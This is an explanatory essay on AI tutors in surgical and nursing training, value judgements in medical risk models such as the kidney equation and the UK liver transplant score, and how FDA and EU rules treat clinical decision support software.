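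A human voice seemed to help during practice even when the words were identical. On the fifth attempt, students who heard the script from a resident scored 0.23 higher than those who heard it from the software. On the realistic task, the two groups scored −0.32 and −0.35. These scores don't support the claim in *Intelligent, Human-Centric Delivery Is Needed to Maximize AI*, a commentary published with the trial (Pugh, Alikhani and Rodman, 2025), that the resident's group also did better on that task.

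Giglio and colleagues conclude that giving human teachers AI data improves learning, but their trial cannot establish this because no group had a human teacher without the data. The trial suggests only that adding a human teacher to the software helped. Even that result could partly reflect one good teacher, since a single resident taught everyone in the most successful group, while two others read the script.

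### The pooled result

Hanna, Gad and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence augmented tutoring vs expert instruction*, combined the three McGill trials with a Taiwanese pilot study of stitching skills, with 268 participants in total. AI tutoring raised OSATS ratings by 0.20 points (95% confidence interval 0.01 to 0.39). This estimate covers only three studies and 159 people because the study by Giglio and colleagues did not use OSATS.

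About 80% of the weight came from the Taiwanese study, which Hanna and colleagues judged to be at high risk of bias, mainly because of how it assigned people to groups. Leaving out any one of the three studies made the result non-significant. Hanna and colleagues rated the evidence as low certainty and doubted that 0.20 points would matter in practice.

The pooled ICEMS result is no more certain. It favours AI by 0.25, but the confidence interval runs from −0.25 to 0.76, and the difference disappears without the 2022 trial. The review also set out to compare AI with teaching that used no AI, but the 2025 trial had no group taught without it.

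AI tutoring did seem to increase extraneous cognitive load, which is the effort of following the teaching as opposed to doing the task. Students taught by AI reported 0.23 points more of it, but this difference depended heavily on the 2024 trial. Hanna and colleagues advise against replacing instructors with AI. They prefer combining the two, but say the combination still needs proper testing.

### Safer but slower

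*AI in Surgical Curriculum Design and Unintended Outcomes for Technical Competencies* (Fazlollahi, Yilmaz and colleagues, 2023) reanalysed the 2022 data to examine how the AI tutor affected the parts of surgery it did not teach, which these averages do not show. The study compared the AI-taught students with the students who had received no feedback, and measured both groups against 14 practising neurosurgeons.

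The tutor's four lessons came from an algorithm that searched 270 performance measures for the few that best separated experts from novices. After training, 52 measures outside those lessons had changed in the AI group but not in the other students. The researchers tested 180 measures without correcting for the number of tests, so chance alone might produce about nine changes, far fewer than 52.

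The AI-taught students damaged less healthy brain tissue than students who received no teaching or feedback, and came within the neurosurgeons' range. But they also moved their dominant hand and removed tumour more slowly than the untaught students. The difference in removal rate was about a third of the neurosurgeons' average rate.

Whether that is a good bargain depends on how bad it is to leave tumour behind compared with injuring healthy brain. Suppose one trainee removes 95% of a tumour and damages 4 cubic millimetres of healthy tissue, while another removes 80% and damages 1. An examiner could give a point for each per cent removed and take away w points for each cubic millimetre damaged. The two trainees tie when

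95 − 4w = 80 − w,

which gives w = 5. If w is lower, the first trainee did better, and if it is higher, the second did. The simulator can measure everything in that line except w, which is a value judgement like the weighing of bleeds against clots.

Learning from experts still requires a choice of w. The method uses whatever balance the recorded surgeons struck, and surgeons with different patients might strike a different one. Searching for the measures that best separate experts from novices also excludes any measure on which both groups perform alike, however much it matters to patients.

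Fazlollahi and colleagues want human experts to weigh the gains against the losses before anyone adopts such a tutor. But human raters also give some skills more weight than others. In the 2022 trial, blinded raters gave higher marks for economy of movement to the AI-taught students than to students who received no feedback, even though the AI-taught students were slower. The raters may have been rewarding steadiness, or they may not have noticed the loss of speed.

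### When the teacher is also the examiner

In the 2024 and 2025 trials, ICEMS both identified the students' errors during practice and graded the students. A student who learns to avoid what ICEMS counts as an error will tend to score better, whether or not the student has become a better surgeon.

Despite the overlap, comparing the three groups in the 2025 trial is reasonably fair, because all of them learned from errors that ICEMS had identified and none had a special advantage in the final test. But the trial compared how well each method brings students up to the software's standard. Without blinded human ratings, it is hard to know whether a surgeon watching the videos would have preferred the same group.

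Yilmaz and colleagues, by contrast, suggest that ICEMS might replace OSATS in simulation. Their evidence is a statistically significant but weak correlation of 0.22 between the two, which means that either ranking accounts for only about 5% of the variation in the other. Dropping the human ratings would also remove the only outside check in the trials.

A better check would measure something that neither the tutor nor the examiner had taught trainees to aim for, such as how much tumour remained or how well they performed on a different model. Giglio and colleagues report that tests on animal tissue are in development. Tests by other laboratories would help too, because one of the McGill researchers has a pending patent on this kind of monitoring.

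### Recording a team

An operation on NeuroVR involves one person and two instruments, while a hospital emergency requires several people to share information, divide up tasks and notice when something has gone wrong. Echeverria and colleagues built TeamVision to record some of this teamwork for student nurses at Monash University in Australia.

Sensors in the simulation room record where each student stands, which way they face and when they speak. Software transcribes the speech and sorts it into types of communication, and an observer adds notes. The teacher then gets a dashboard with graphs of how the team set priorities, worked together and communicated, for use in the debriefing straight after the case.

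The researchers spent five months designing TeamVision with five teachers. An earlier prototype offered three fixed graphs, which were not always relevant, so the new version lets teachers choose what to show. The researchers tried it in an ordinary nursing course with 221 students in 56 teams. They recorded 26 debriefings led by six teachers, and interviewed 15 students and five of the teachers.

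Echeverria and colleagues conclude that TeamVision makes debriefing more flexible. They studied how teachers used it and whether people found it useful, accurate and trustworthy. These questions are worth asking, but the answers don't show whether the students became better nurses.

Mistakes in such a system could be harder to spot than mistakes about force or bleeding. Teams learn to repeat instructions back, so a nurse who hears "give one milligram" says "one milligram" before giving the drug. If the software credits both phrases to the same student, the graph will show an instruction that nobody acknowledged. The software could also record the speech accurately but misinterpret what happened. A student who is silent for two minutes may have frozen, or may be counting chest compressions in her head. The people who were there can usually correct such mistakes if the teacher asks them before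 treating the graph as a finding.

Some software goes further and writes the report for the debriefing. Hanna and colleagues describe a Chinese trial of one such program, SmartCoach, in which 18 inexperienced surgeons removed gallbladders from real patients under supervision. The program identified the stages and critical actions in a video of each operation and produced a report that pointed out problems. Surgeons in one group had a 30-minute coaching session based on the report, while the others studied on their own.

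The coached surgeons improved more in both performance and safety. But they had a coach as well as a report, so the trial doesn't separate the benefit of the software from the benefit of having someone to talk to.

### Meaning, passing and distress

In TeamVision, the teacher decides what a pattern means. The position data might show that one student spent most of a simulated emergency by the door. The teacher can ask why, and may learn that she was calling for help, or that she had felt pushed aside. The teacher also decides whether to raise the pattern with the team. Showing everyone the data could start a useful discussion about sharing the work, or it could humiliate the student.

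Passing or failing a trainee is a bigger decision, and software already makes a small version of it. The Virtual Operative Assistant decided when each student could move from the safety stage to the movement stage. All 23 students passed the first stage, and 14 had completed the second by the end of the session. According to its designers, ICEMS could also provide a summative assessment, which is a final grade rather than advice during training.

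A pass mark works like the treatment threshold. An examiner who thinks passing an unready surgeon is nine times as bad as holding back a ready one should pass a trainee only if there is at least a 90% chance that they are ready. A hospital that is very short of surgeons might accept a lower chance, because its patients also suffer when nobody is available to operate.

ICEMS cannot yet estimate the probability that a trainee is ready, let alone judge how bad each mistake would be. Its score measures how closely someone's technique resembles an expert's, and the McGill trials did not link the score to patient outcomes. *Artificial Intelligence in Medical Education*, a review of 42 studies, found that AI was about as accurate as experts at distinguishing skilled surgeons from novices in simulation. An examiner's task is harder because two trainees on either side of a pass mark may hardly differ,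 unlike a neurosurgeon and a first-year medical student.

Distress is even harder to score. Debriefing normally covers how trainees felt, and Echeverria and colleagues note that some find it stressful just to watch themselves on video. Pugh and colleagues say that AI cannot yet provide mentorship or emotional framing, by which they mean helping a trainee make sense of a difficult experience.

Being kind to students and teaching them well can also conflict. In the 2022 trial, students with a human instructor felt more relaxed during practice than students taught by AI, but did no better on ICEMS than students with no feedback. In the 2025 trial, the students who got personal instruction did best, but reported more negative feelings, such as frustration and fear, than those taught by software alone. Pugh and colleagues argue that some difficulty helps people remember what they learn.

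A teacher who sees a student struggling can stop the case, make it easier or let it continue. The right choice depends partly on how much distress is justified to train a better surgeon. ICEMS does not measure distress, so the McGill researchers had to ask the students about it in questionnaires.

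## Can data analysis be kept free of value judgements?

In the treatment threshold, only B and H depend on values, and the probability is taken to be a plain fact. If that is right, people can leave the probability to a machine and make every value judgement themselves. Philosophers of science have argued since at least the 1950s about whether anyone can produce such a probability without making value judgements.

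### The argument from inductive risk

Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, argues that value judgements are part of a scientist's job. His argument has four steps:

1. Scientists, as scientists, accept or reject hypotheses.
2. Evidence never proves a hypothesis for certain, so accepting one means deciding that the evidence is strong enough.
3. How strong the evidence has to be depends on how bad a mistake would be.
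4. How bad a mistake would be is a value judgement.

Rudner compares testing a drug for poison with checking a batch of belt buckles for faults. A manufacturer could reasonably sell the buckles on evidence that would be far too weak for the drug. Researchers also choose how much evidence to require when they test for statistical significance at the 5% level. They accept that when there is no real effect, they will still report one about one time in 20. The philosopher Carl Hempel later used the term "inductive risk" for the chance of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis.

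The more familiar arguments that science involves value judgements are that scientists have biases and that they choose which problems to study. Rudner thought these arguments were weak because his opponents could answer that a good scientist tries to keep bias out, and that choosing a problem happens before the science starts. But even a scientist with no biases would have to decide how much evidence is enough.

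### Jeffrey's reply

Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, rejects the first step. Suppose tests on a sample make it 99.9% probable that a batch of polio vaccine contains no active virus. A doctor about to inoculate a child may want more certainty than that, while a vet treating a pet monkey may be satisfied. No single decision to accept or reject the batch as safe suits both, and always using the strictest standard doesn't help, because it is too strict for the vet. Jeffrey concludes that scientists should neither accept nor reject the hypothesis, but report its probability and let the doctor and the vet each apply their own utilities.

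The same reasoning supports letting AI analyse the data while people make the decisions. It also explains why two men can both use an estimate of a 15% risk of prostate cancer, even if they have different thresholds for acting on it.

Rudner had anticipated this reply. He pointed out that a scientist who reports a probability of 99.9% has still accepted a hypothesis, that the probability is 99.9%. Jeffrey answered that scientists shouldn't accept that hypothesis either. But he counted Rudner's objection among the most serious difficulties for his view, and admitted that these difficulties might be fatal to it.

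In medicine, this objection is less serious than it looks. An analyst can give a range around the 15% and check it against follow-up records. If the true figure is 14%, few decisions will change. Follow-up records help much less when people disagree about what to count as cancer.

### Choices made before the probability

Douglas (2000) argues in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* that scientists take inductive risks long before they reach a conclusion. One of her examples is a study that toxicologists at Dow Chemical published in 1978. They gave rats dioxin, a toxic pollutant, for two years and then checked their livers for tumours. Pathologists re-read the same slides in 1980 for the US Environmental Protection Agency and in 1990 for the paper industry, and the three readings produced different tumour counts. In 1990 the seven pathologists could not agree how to classify the abnormalities,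 so they voted. Their lower estimate of the risk led Maine to relax its rules.

A pathologist who calls every borderline slide healthy will miss some cancers, which may leave regulation too weak to protect the public, while calling them all cancerous may impose needless costs on industry. Hiding which rats had received dioxin would normally keep these consequences from influencing how pathologists read the slides. It couldn't in this study, because the livers of rats on the two higher doses showed other damage that the pathologists recognised, and most of the borderline slides came from those rats.

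Scientists also disagreed about whether dioxin has a safe dose. The study had about 50 female rats at each dose, too few to detect a 1% rise in cancer, so it could not show who was right. Countries that assumed a safe dose allowed about 100 times as much dioxin in the environment as countries that did not.

Developers of medical AI face the same problem with their training labels. Suppose that of every 100 men with a certain set of blood markers, 8 clearly have high-grade prostate cancer and another 4 have biopsy slides that experts disagree about. A model will put these men's risk at 12% if its developers count the borderline slides as cancer, and at 8% if they count them as harmless. A man whose threshold for having a biopsy is 10% should have one according to the first estimate but not the second. Either model would pass a calibration check, because its predictions match its own labels.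 In choosing the labels, the developers have already weighed missed cancers against false alarms, and the man may not know this when he sets his threshold.

Douglas sets limits on her own argument. Values can affect how much evidence a scientist demands, but wanting something to be true is never evidence for it. Values play no role when there is almost no doubt about the answer, or when a mistake would affect nobody outside the field.

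Developers can also repair much of Jeffrey's division by reporting their choices along with the result. The developers of the prostate model could publish both the 8% and the 12%. But this soon becomes impractical, since ten choices with two options each would produce 1,024 versions of the model. Developers have to settle most of the choices themselves and report the results of each option only for the few that would change many patients' decisions. Picking out those few is partly a value judgement, so the rejoinder to Jeffrey is right to that extent. But it doesn't show that a risk estimate is merely an opinion, or that the person who produces it should also decide what to do.

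### Race in the kidney equation

Doctors usually use the level of creatinine, a waste product, to estimate how well the kidneys filter blood, because measuring filtration directly is much less convenient. The estimate helps them diagnose kidney disease, adjust drug doses and decide who qualifies for a transplant. Yu and colleagues use the equation for this estimate to show that even a simple formula involves value judgements.

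Until 2021, guidelines recommended adjusting estimates of kidney function according to whether the patient was Black. Researchers had added the adjustment to bring the estimates closer to directly measured kidney function. It gave Black patients a higher estimate, indicating healthier kidneys, than other patients with the same blood test result, age and sex. Suppose a hospital considers patients for a transplant once their estimate falls to 20, and two patients, one of them Black, would both score 19 without the adjustment. If the adjustment adds 16%, the Black patient scores 22 and has to become sicker before she qualifies, while the other patient already does.

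In 2020, major US hospitals began to challenge the adjustment because it could delay transplants and treated race as a biological fact. A national task force then recommended a new equation, fitted without race and meant to balance accuracy with fairness. In 2023, the US transplant network told hospitals to credit Black candidates with the waiting time they had lost under the old equation.

More data could show which equation is more accurate on average, but not how much accuracy is worth giving up for fairer access. Yu and colleagues argue that focusing only on accuracy, or on only some of the outcomes, is itself a value judgement. A lower estimate may let a Black patient join the transplant list sooner, but it may also lead her doctor to prescribe less of a useful drug, or none at all. Like the batch of vaccine, one estimate has to serve several decisions in which mistakes have different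 consequences.

### Cost as a stand-in for illness

The next model could have been perfectly accurate and still unfair. US health systems used software to choose patients for programmes that gave extra help to people with complex needs. The software predicted how much each patient's care would cost, on the assumption that sicker patients cost more. But the US spends less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, partly because Black patients have less access to care. Obermeyer and colleagues showed in 2019 that the software therefore underestimated Black patients' needs.

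Suppose two patients are equally ill, but one receives $10,000 of care a year and the other only $7,000, because she cannot get time off work to see a doctor. A model that predicts both costs exactly will still rank the first patient above the second, even if it has no information about race and is trained on more patients.

Narayanan, Wang and colleagues argue in *Does the UK's liver transplant matching algorithm systematically exclude younger patients?* that what a model predicts often matters more for fairness than the information it uses. They use the term "target-construct mismatch" for the error of predicting something other than what the model's users want to know.

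Choosing to predict cost is not strictly an inductive risk, because the developers could have been right about every patient's costs. Rudner's opponents would probably have called it a choice of problem and placed it outside the science. But that classification would not have helped the staff who used the scores. They needed to know about illness, and Jeffrey's division requires the people who decide to receive the probability of something they care about.

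Predicting illness directly would have been better, but someone would still have had to choose how to measure it. Counting chronic conditions would favour patients with many mild ones. Predicting emergency admissions would favour patients who are likely to reach a hospital, and could miss some of the same people that predicting cost misses.

### Five years in the liver score

About 700 people in the UK are waiting for a liver at any time, and 69 died waiting in one recent year, according to BBC News' *Young people wait four times longer for liver transplants*. Before 2018, hospitals mainly prioritised the patients in their region with the most severe disease. Since then, NHS Blood and Transplant, the public body that runs organ donation, has ranked most adults on a national list by a Transplant Benefit Score. The score is the difference between how long a patient is predicted to live with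 the liver and how long without a transplant, based on 28 facts about the donor and the patient. The patient with the highest score gets the first offer.

The predictions stop at five years. According to Narayanan and colleagues, the developers chose this limit because they had only five years of follow-up data readily available. In 2015, three years before the scheme began, a patient group warned that the limit would understate the benefit to younger people.

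In 2024, researchers modelled the scores of patients from Scotland's liver transplant unit. The older and younger patients had equally severe disease by the standard measures. The figures are medians, so the score is not exactly the difference between the two rows above it.

| | Aged 60 or over | Aged 25 to 49 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Predicted survival without a transplant | 263 days | 861 days |
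| Predicted survival with a transplant, up to five years | 1,599 days | 1,573 days |
| Transplant Benefit Score | 1,317 | 706 |

With a transplant, both groups come close to the five-year limit of about 1,826 days, so the score leaves out the decades a younger patient may live beyond it. Suppose a typical older patient would actually live 12 years with a new liver and a typical younger one 30. Subtracting the years each could expect without it leaves a gain of about 11 years for the older patient and 28 for the younger one, which reverses the ranking.

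Counting whole lifetimes would not be neutral either, because it would put most young adults ahead of most older people, including some older people who would die within months. NHS Blood and Transplant's liver policy describes transplant benefit as combining how much patients need a transplant with how much they would gain from a particular liver. But Narayanan and colleagues point out that the score mostly measures need, because the predictions with a transplant hardly differ between patients. That might satisfy someone who thinks livers should go to the patients who would otherwise die soonest.

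Part of the dispute is about facts. The score assumes that older patients die much sooner without a transplant than equally ill younger ones, and limited follow-up or biased waiting-list data may have exaggerated the difference. The first version also contained an error that people could recognise without weighing one patient's interests against another's. It predicted that having cancer would make a patient live longer on the waiting list, so patients with cancer rarely received livers through the score until a revision in 2022.

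Other choices are harder to spot. NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme* (2021) records that unexpected results from updating the score's estimates led the scheme's advisers to examine which years of patient registrations to use as the baseline. They switched from the earliest year to the latest group, 2013 to 2016. In 2023, after another discussion, the scheme stopped counting whether a patient was in hospital. Few patients could have known that such choices affected their place in the queue.

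The scheme's defenders point to the deaths it seems to have prevented. Allen, Taylor and colleagues (2024), in *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom*, report that deaths on the waiting list fell in the scheme's first two years, while survival after a transplant did not get worse. The later figures, in NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme Ninety Month Review* (October 2025), are less clear. Before the scheme, 10% to 11% of patients died or became too ill for a transplant within a year of joining the list. Since then, the share has ranged from 6% to 12%. One-year survival after a transplant has not changed significantly.

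Even the early improvement may have come from sharing livers nationally rather than from the formula, as Narayanan and colleagues suggest. In any case, fewer deaths overall would not show that the scheme treats younger patients fairly. When BBC News reported on the scheme, younger patients were waiting 156 days longer on average than patients over 60. Palak Trivedi, a liver specialist in Birmingham, told the *Financial Times* in 2023 that nobody under 45 could score high enough to get priority, however ill they were.

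The British Liver Trust's *Your voice matters* (2025) invited patients to contribute to an official review of whether the scheme should continue in its current form. In PSC Support's *Public NLOS Review Joint Patient Response* (2025), patient groups asked for independent experts to review the algorithm, because the weight it gave to each factor was unclear. PSC Support represents people with primary sclerosing cholangitis, a disease of the bile ducts that often begins in early adulthood.

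The review's draft report recommended substantial changes, according to *NLOS*, the charity PSC Support's response of 29 September 2025. The new score would be based on need and could include quality of life. It would not use age as an unadjusted variable, and patients could appeal against their priority. The draft also noted that no well-tested measure of quality of life exists for this purpose. The existing scheme was still running in October 2025.

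Removing age would be easy to explain, but Narayanan and colleagues prefer two other remedies. One is to collect longer follow-up data. The other is to decide what share of livers each age group should receive and make the algorithm meet those targets. Setting targets would make the value judgement explicit, although someone would then have to defend them.

Jeffrey's division is little help here because it relies on someone later in the process who can combine the probability with their own utilities, as the doctor and the vet do. No one can do this with the liver score, since the calculation itself produces the ranking. A patient can turn down a liver but cannot move up the list by explaining what she has to lose, and her doctors cannot overrule the score. Doctors have more discretion over livers from donors whose hearts had stopped, which go to transplant centres instead of named patients.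 These livers were used in about a quarter of liver transplants in the scheme's first seven and a half years, and PSC Support calls them a lifeline for some of the patients it represents.

### The growth hormone case

The liver score applies one set of values to everybody, while a large language model can generate arguments from almost any set a user requests. Yu and colleagues showed this by giving GPT-4 the role of the short 14-year-old's doctor, insurer or parents. An insurer could draft a refusal with the same model that the parents use to draft their appeal.

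Even the facts in this case contain a judgement. The boy's hormone level peaked at 8 in a standard test. Doctors in the US count a result above 10 as normal, while those in many other countries use a cut-off of 7, so he would be diagnosed with a deficiency in the US but not in those countries. Like any threshold, the cut-off depends partly on how bad it is to miss a real deficiency and how bad it is to diagnose one that isn't there.

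Yu and colleagues contrast the older boy with an 8-year-old who is much shorter for his age, has a hormone level below 2 and carries a mutation that explains it. Treating the younger child is uncontroversial because people with different values would all support it. In the older boy's case, changing the model's role should change how it weighs an extra 2 centimetres against two years of injections, but not its estimate of how likely he is to gain them. His doctor can check this by asking for the probability separately in each role. If the probability changes, the role has affected the analysis as well as the advice.

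Even when a user does not assign a model a role, its answers reflect somebody's values. Only about 40 contractors helped to fine-tune InstructGPT, and its developers selected them partly for their sensitivity to the preferences of different groups. A label could at least disclose a model's default values to the boy's family.

### What to settle in advance

Developers have to make some choices before any patient arrives, because the same model serves everyone. They choose what it predicts and over how many years, whose records to train it on, and how experts label borderline cases. They can publish these choices and invite patients to challenge them before the model is in use. Rudner thought scientists could be objective only if they were precise about their value judgements.

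When patients compete for something scarce, someone also has to decide in advance how to weigh the relevant factors, because the same formula must apply to every patient. Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, agrees with critics that Rudner's argument had flaws, but defends his conclusion for scientists who advise policymakers. Part of her case rests on the difference between private and public decisions. Ranking patients for livers is a public decision, and Narayanan and colleagues want the public to choose its guiding principle democratically. Patients whose circumstances the rule does not cover would still need an appeals process.

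A biopsy is closer to a private decision, because one man can weigh the outcomes differently without taking anything from another. Growth hormone treatment involves both a shared decision and a private one. An insurer's decision about whether to pay for it affects everyone who shares the cost, so a general rule makes sense, but the boy and his parents should decide whether the injections are worth the trouble.

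Patients can wait until the consultation to weigh what matters to them, provided that the doctor knows which cancers the estimate includes. She could tell the man with the 10% threshold that his risk is 8% without the borderline cancers and 12% with them, and ask how much he would want to know about a borderline one.

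## Where do medical device regulators draw the line?

A company may need permission to sell software that doctors use to estimate a patient's risk. In the US, this depends on whether the software counts as a medical device. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates devices and can demand evidence that they are safe and effective before they go on sale. In 2016, Congress exempted some clinical decision support software, which gives clinicians information or recommendations about a patient.

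### The four criteria

FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), the agency's guidance to developers, explains how it interprets the exemption. Software has to meet all four criteria:

1. It does not analyse medical images, or signals and patterns from laboratory instruments or sensors.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a patient's test results or a clinical guideline.
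3. It supports a health professional's decisions about preventing, diagnosing or treating a disease, or makes recommendations about them.
4. It lets the professional independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they don't rely mainly on the software.

The first two criteria separate raw data from findings someone has already made. Software that reads an ECG or a mammogram fails them, but software that uses a radiologist's written report can pass. The prostate model could probably qualify if it combined a man's age and PSA result with a radiologist's grading of his scan, but not if it read the scan itself. The number of measurements also matters. One blood glucose result is medical information, while a stream of readings from a glucose monitor is a pattern, though the FDA admits a continuum between the two.

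The information the software uses must also have a recognised link to the patient's care, supported by sources such as guidelines or peer-reviewed studies. For example, software that predicts heart disease from blood pressure and smoking can fall outside regulation, but not if it also uses genetic data with no established relevance. A model that relies on a newly discovered pattern in patients' records would therefore be unlikely to fall outside regulation, even if it used no images.

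Under the third criterion, the user must be a health professional. Software that makes recommendations to patients or carers is a device, although the FDA chooses not to enforce its rules for some low-risk products. Software that gives advice about growth hormone could therefore be exempt if it advises the short boy's doctor, but regulated if it gives the same advice to his parents.

Two of the FDA's examples show how the fourth criterion can decide whether a program is a device. Both programs search a database of clinical studies and rank treatments for a patient, one for cancer and the other for depression. The cancer program gives the doctor the full study reports and shows which studies best match the patient, so it is exempt. The depression program does neither, so it is a device.

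### One recommendation instead of a list

The FDA published revised guidance on clinical decision support software on 6 January 2026. Under the 2022 version, software generally had to offer a list of options. *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), by the law firm Covington, points out that this was awkward when only one option made sense. The FDA had defended its 2022 position as recently as January 2025, according to the National Law Review (2026).

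The FDA now says it does not intend to enforce the law against software that gives a single recommendation, provided that only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria for "non-device" software. Such software still fails the third criterion because it gives one specific output. *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026), from the law firm Cooley, describes the policy as a change in what can count as "non-device" software, but the guidance changes only enforcement. Developers get much the same freedom in practice as they would from a change in the criteria, but the FDA could take it away without asking Congress.

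Covington also notes that the FDA does not define "clinically appropriate". Some of the agency's examples are uncontroversial, such as software that suggests a particular antibiotic based on a patient's symptoms and previous treatment. In another example, software recommends a single course for each person with chronic back pain, such as conservative treatment or referral to a surgeon, but two people with the same pain and scan report could reasonably disagree about surgery.

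In a third example, the software recommends a treatment plan for someone with cognitive impairment, based partly on what the patient prefers. If a different preference would have changed the plan, then more than one plan was clinically appropriate before the patient's preferences were known.

### Urgent decisions

Law firms disagree about how much the revision changed for urgent decisions. Sheppard Mullin's *“Deregulation” on the Menu* (2026) describes a significant shift in the FDA's approach to digital health. The National Law Review reports that the FDA removed urgency from the third criterion, while Covington says the agency moved it to the fourth and kept the same overall approach. Cooley thinks the FDA now considers urgency under both.

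The guidance supports Covington. Under the fourth criterion, it rules out software for critical, time-sensitive decisions because a clinician is unlikely to have time to review the basis for the advice. Cooley was writing on 20 January, before the FDA reissued the guidance on 29 January to delete a stray reference to urgency under the third criterion. The confusion is understandable, because in some of the examples urgent software still fails both criteria.

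The FDA's main worry is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. A clinician might follow wrong advice, or fail to act because the software gave no prompt. The FDA says this bias gets worse when people have little time. As Cooley complains, the agency cites only one paper for this claim, from a 2004 aerospace conference. The Senate HELP Committee's *Letter to FDA on Clinical Decision Support* (2024) had already asked what evidence the FDA had reviewed.

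One old paper is weak evidence for such an important rule. But the rule would make sense even without automation bias, because a doctor with two minutes to act doesn't have time to read a clinical study.

The guidance doesn't define exactly when a decision becomes urgent. Software that estimates a patient's general risk of a heart attack or stroke can go unregulated, but software that predicts one within 24 hours cannot. Similarly, the FDA doesn't regulate software that estimates the risk of dying within a year of a lung transplant, but it does regulate software that uses near real-time measurements to predict death during the operation.

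### Three products

The table applies the criteria to three products from the FDA's examples.

| Criterion | Treatment options for kidney failure | Sepsis alarm | ECG software that detects an irregular heartbeat |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No images or signals | Meets | Meets | Fails |
| Uses medical information | Meets | Meets | Fails |
| Supports a clinician's decision | Meets | Fails | Fails |
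| Basis open to review | Meets | Fails | Assumed to meet |
| Result | Exempt | Device | Device |

The kidney software matches a patient's diagnosis and test results to clinical guidelines. It is exempt only because it identifies the guidelines, shows how the patient fits them and warns the doctor if information is missing. The sepsis alarm may use the same kinds of records, but it isn't exempt, because it alerts staff that a patient has a life-threatening condition and is meant to prompt a quick response. The ECG software isn't exempt either, however long the doctor has to check its answer, because it analyses a signal and gives a specific diagnosis.

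### Eye screening without a specialist

Regulators can still allow software that counts as a device to detect disease autonomously. On 11 April 2018, the FDA authorised IDx-DR, the first AI device to do so. It looks for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina that can cause blindness. No specialist has to review the result, so a primary care clinic can run the test, according to Jones Day's *FDA Permits Marketing of First Autonomous Artificial Intelligence-Based Medical Device* (2018).

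A staff member photographs the patient's eyes and uploads the pictures. If the pictures are clear enough, the software reports either that it has found more than mild retinopathy and the patient should see an eye specialist, or that it has not and the patient should be tested again in a year.

IDx-DR's narrow task made its autonomy easier to accept. FDA's *De Novo Classification Request for IDx-DR* limits the device to adults with diabetes who have not previously been diagnosed with retinopathy, and classifies it as moderate-risk (Class II). Review of Optometry's *Artificial Intelligence Takes on Diabetic Retinopathy* lists people who should not have the test, including pregnant women and patients with blurred vision or previous eye surgery. Many of these people need to see a specialist regardless of the software's result.

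The developers could also check the software against a known answer. The University of Iowa's *FDA's first clearance of AI for autonomous detection of diabetic retinopathy* (2018) describes a trial of the software in its intended setting, primary care offices. The software detected 87.4% of patients with more than mild retinopathy and correctly ruled it out in 89.5% of those without it. The university employed the system's designer, so it was not neutral, but the FDA also had the data.

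Those figures mean the device misses about one case in eight. But for many patients, the alternative was no examination. An FDA official quoted in Retinal Physician's *FDA Approves First AI Device to Detect Diabetic Retinopathy* said that about half of people with diabetes do not see an eye doctor every year.

Suppose 100 of every 1,000 people with diabetes have more than mild retinopathy. If eye doctors never made a mistake but saw only half of the 1,000, they would find 50 cases. If all 1,000 had the software test instead, it would find about 87. It would also send about 95 people to a specialist unnecessarily.

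Deciding whether 37 more cases are worth 95 unnecessary appointments is a value judgement, and so is referring people only when their disease is more than mild. The developers and the FDA made both judgements for everyone who takes the test. Few patients would object, because they could lose their sight if a case is missed, while a false alarm usually means one unnecessary appointment.

### Generative AI

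The FDA has not yet decided how to regulate generative AI, which includes large language models. Its January guidance mentions AI only briefly, as one method developers might need to explain. According to the trade publication MedTech Dive, no medical device on the US market uses generative AI in a regulated way.

On 18 August 2026, the FDA published a discussion paper that would rate software on two scales, according to *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026). The first scale covers what the software does, in four steps: giving information, directing someone to act, acting under a professional's supervision, and acting alone. The second measures how much harm a wrong output could do. MedTech Dive reports that the FDA's examples include software that prescribes antibiotics for a sore throat and software that starts clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke. Both act alone, but a mistake with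 the stroke treatment would do much more harm.

The FDA stresses that the paper is neither policy nor draft guidance. It asks for comments by 19 October 2026, and *GenAI*, from RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists, reports more than 500 comments. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that the paper does not settle which generative AI functions are devices. A chatbot that advises doctors might therefore avoid device regulation if its developers could meet the four criteria. The criterion on review would probably be the hardest to meet, because nobody can fully trace a language model's answer to its sources.

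The proposed scales work well when someone can check whether an output is wrong. Lenz describes tests that would compare a model's clinical knowledge and safety with set standards before clinicians confirm its performance on real cases. These tests could detect a wrong drug dose, but they could detect that a model puts too much weight on survival and too little on comfort only if someone had first decided the right balance.

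Many medical products will depend on a general-purpose AI model from another company. Covington reports that the FDA wants to know how device makers could detect and respond to updates to that model. An update might change how the product weighs a treatment's outcomes without changing its score on a test of medical facts.

### Human oversight in the EU

Under the EU's Medical Device Regulation, software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment is generally a device, and an independent body usually has to assess it before sale. The EU has no equivalent of the American exemption for advice that a clinician can review.

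The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, adds duties for AI that it classes as high-risk. This category includes AI in medical devices that need an independent assessment. It also includes emergency triage software, which helps decide who gets treated first, and software that public authorities use to decide who is eligible for healthcare services.

Article 14 of the Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Whoever oversees the system must be able to:

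- understand what it can and cannot do, and notice when it goes wrong
- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- ignore, override or reverse its output
- stop it safely

Hospitals must give this job to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

Article 14 requires that people be able to intervene, but it does not require a person to make each medical decision. An autonomous eye test could probably comply if clinic staff understood its limits and could disregard a result. A triage nurse must be able to move a patient up the queue, but Article 14 doesn't specify whether the queue should favour the sickest patients or those most likely to survive. The Act's provisions on biased data and fundamental rights limit how the queue can be ordered, but don't prescribe an order.

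None of these high-risk duties applies yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law, postponed them in 2026. They will apply from 2 December 2027 (originally August 2026) to uses that the Act lists separately, such as emergency triage, and from 2 August 2028 (originally August 2027) to AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

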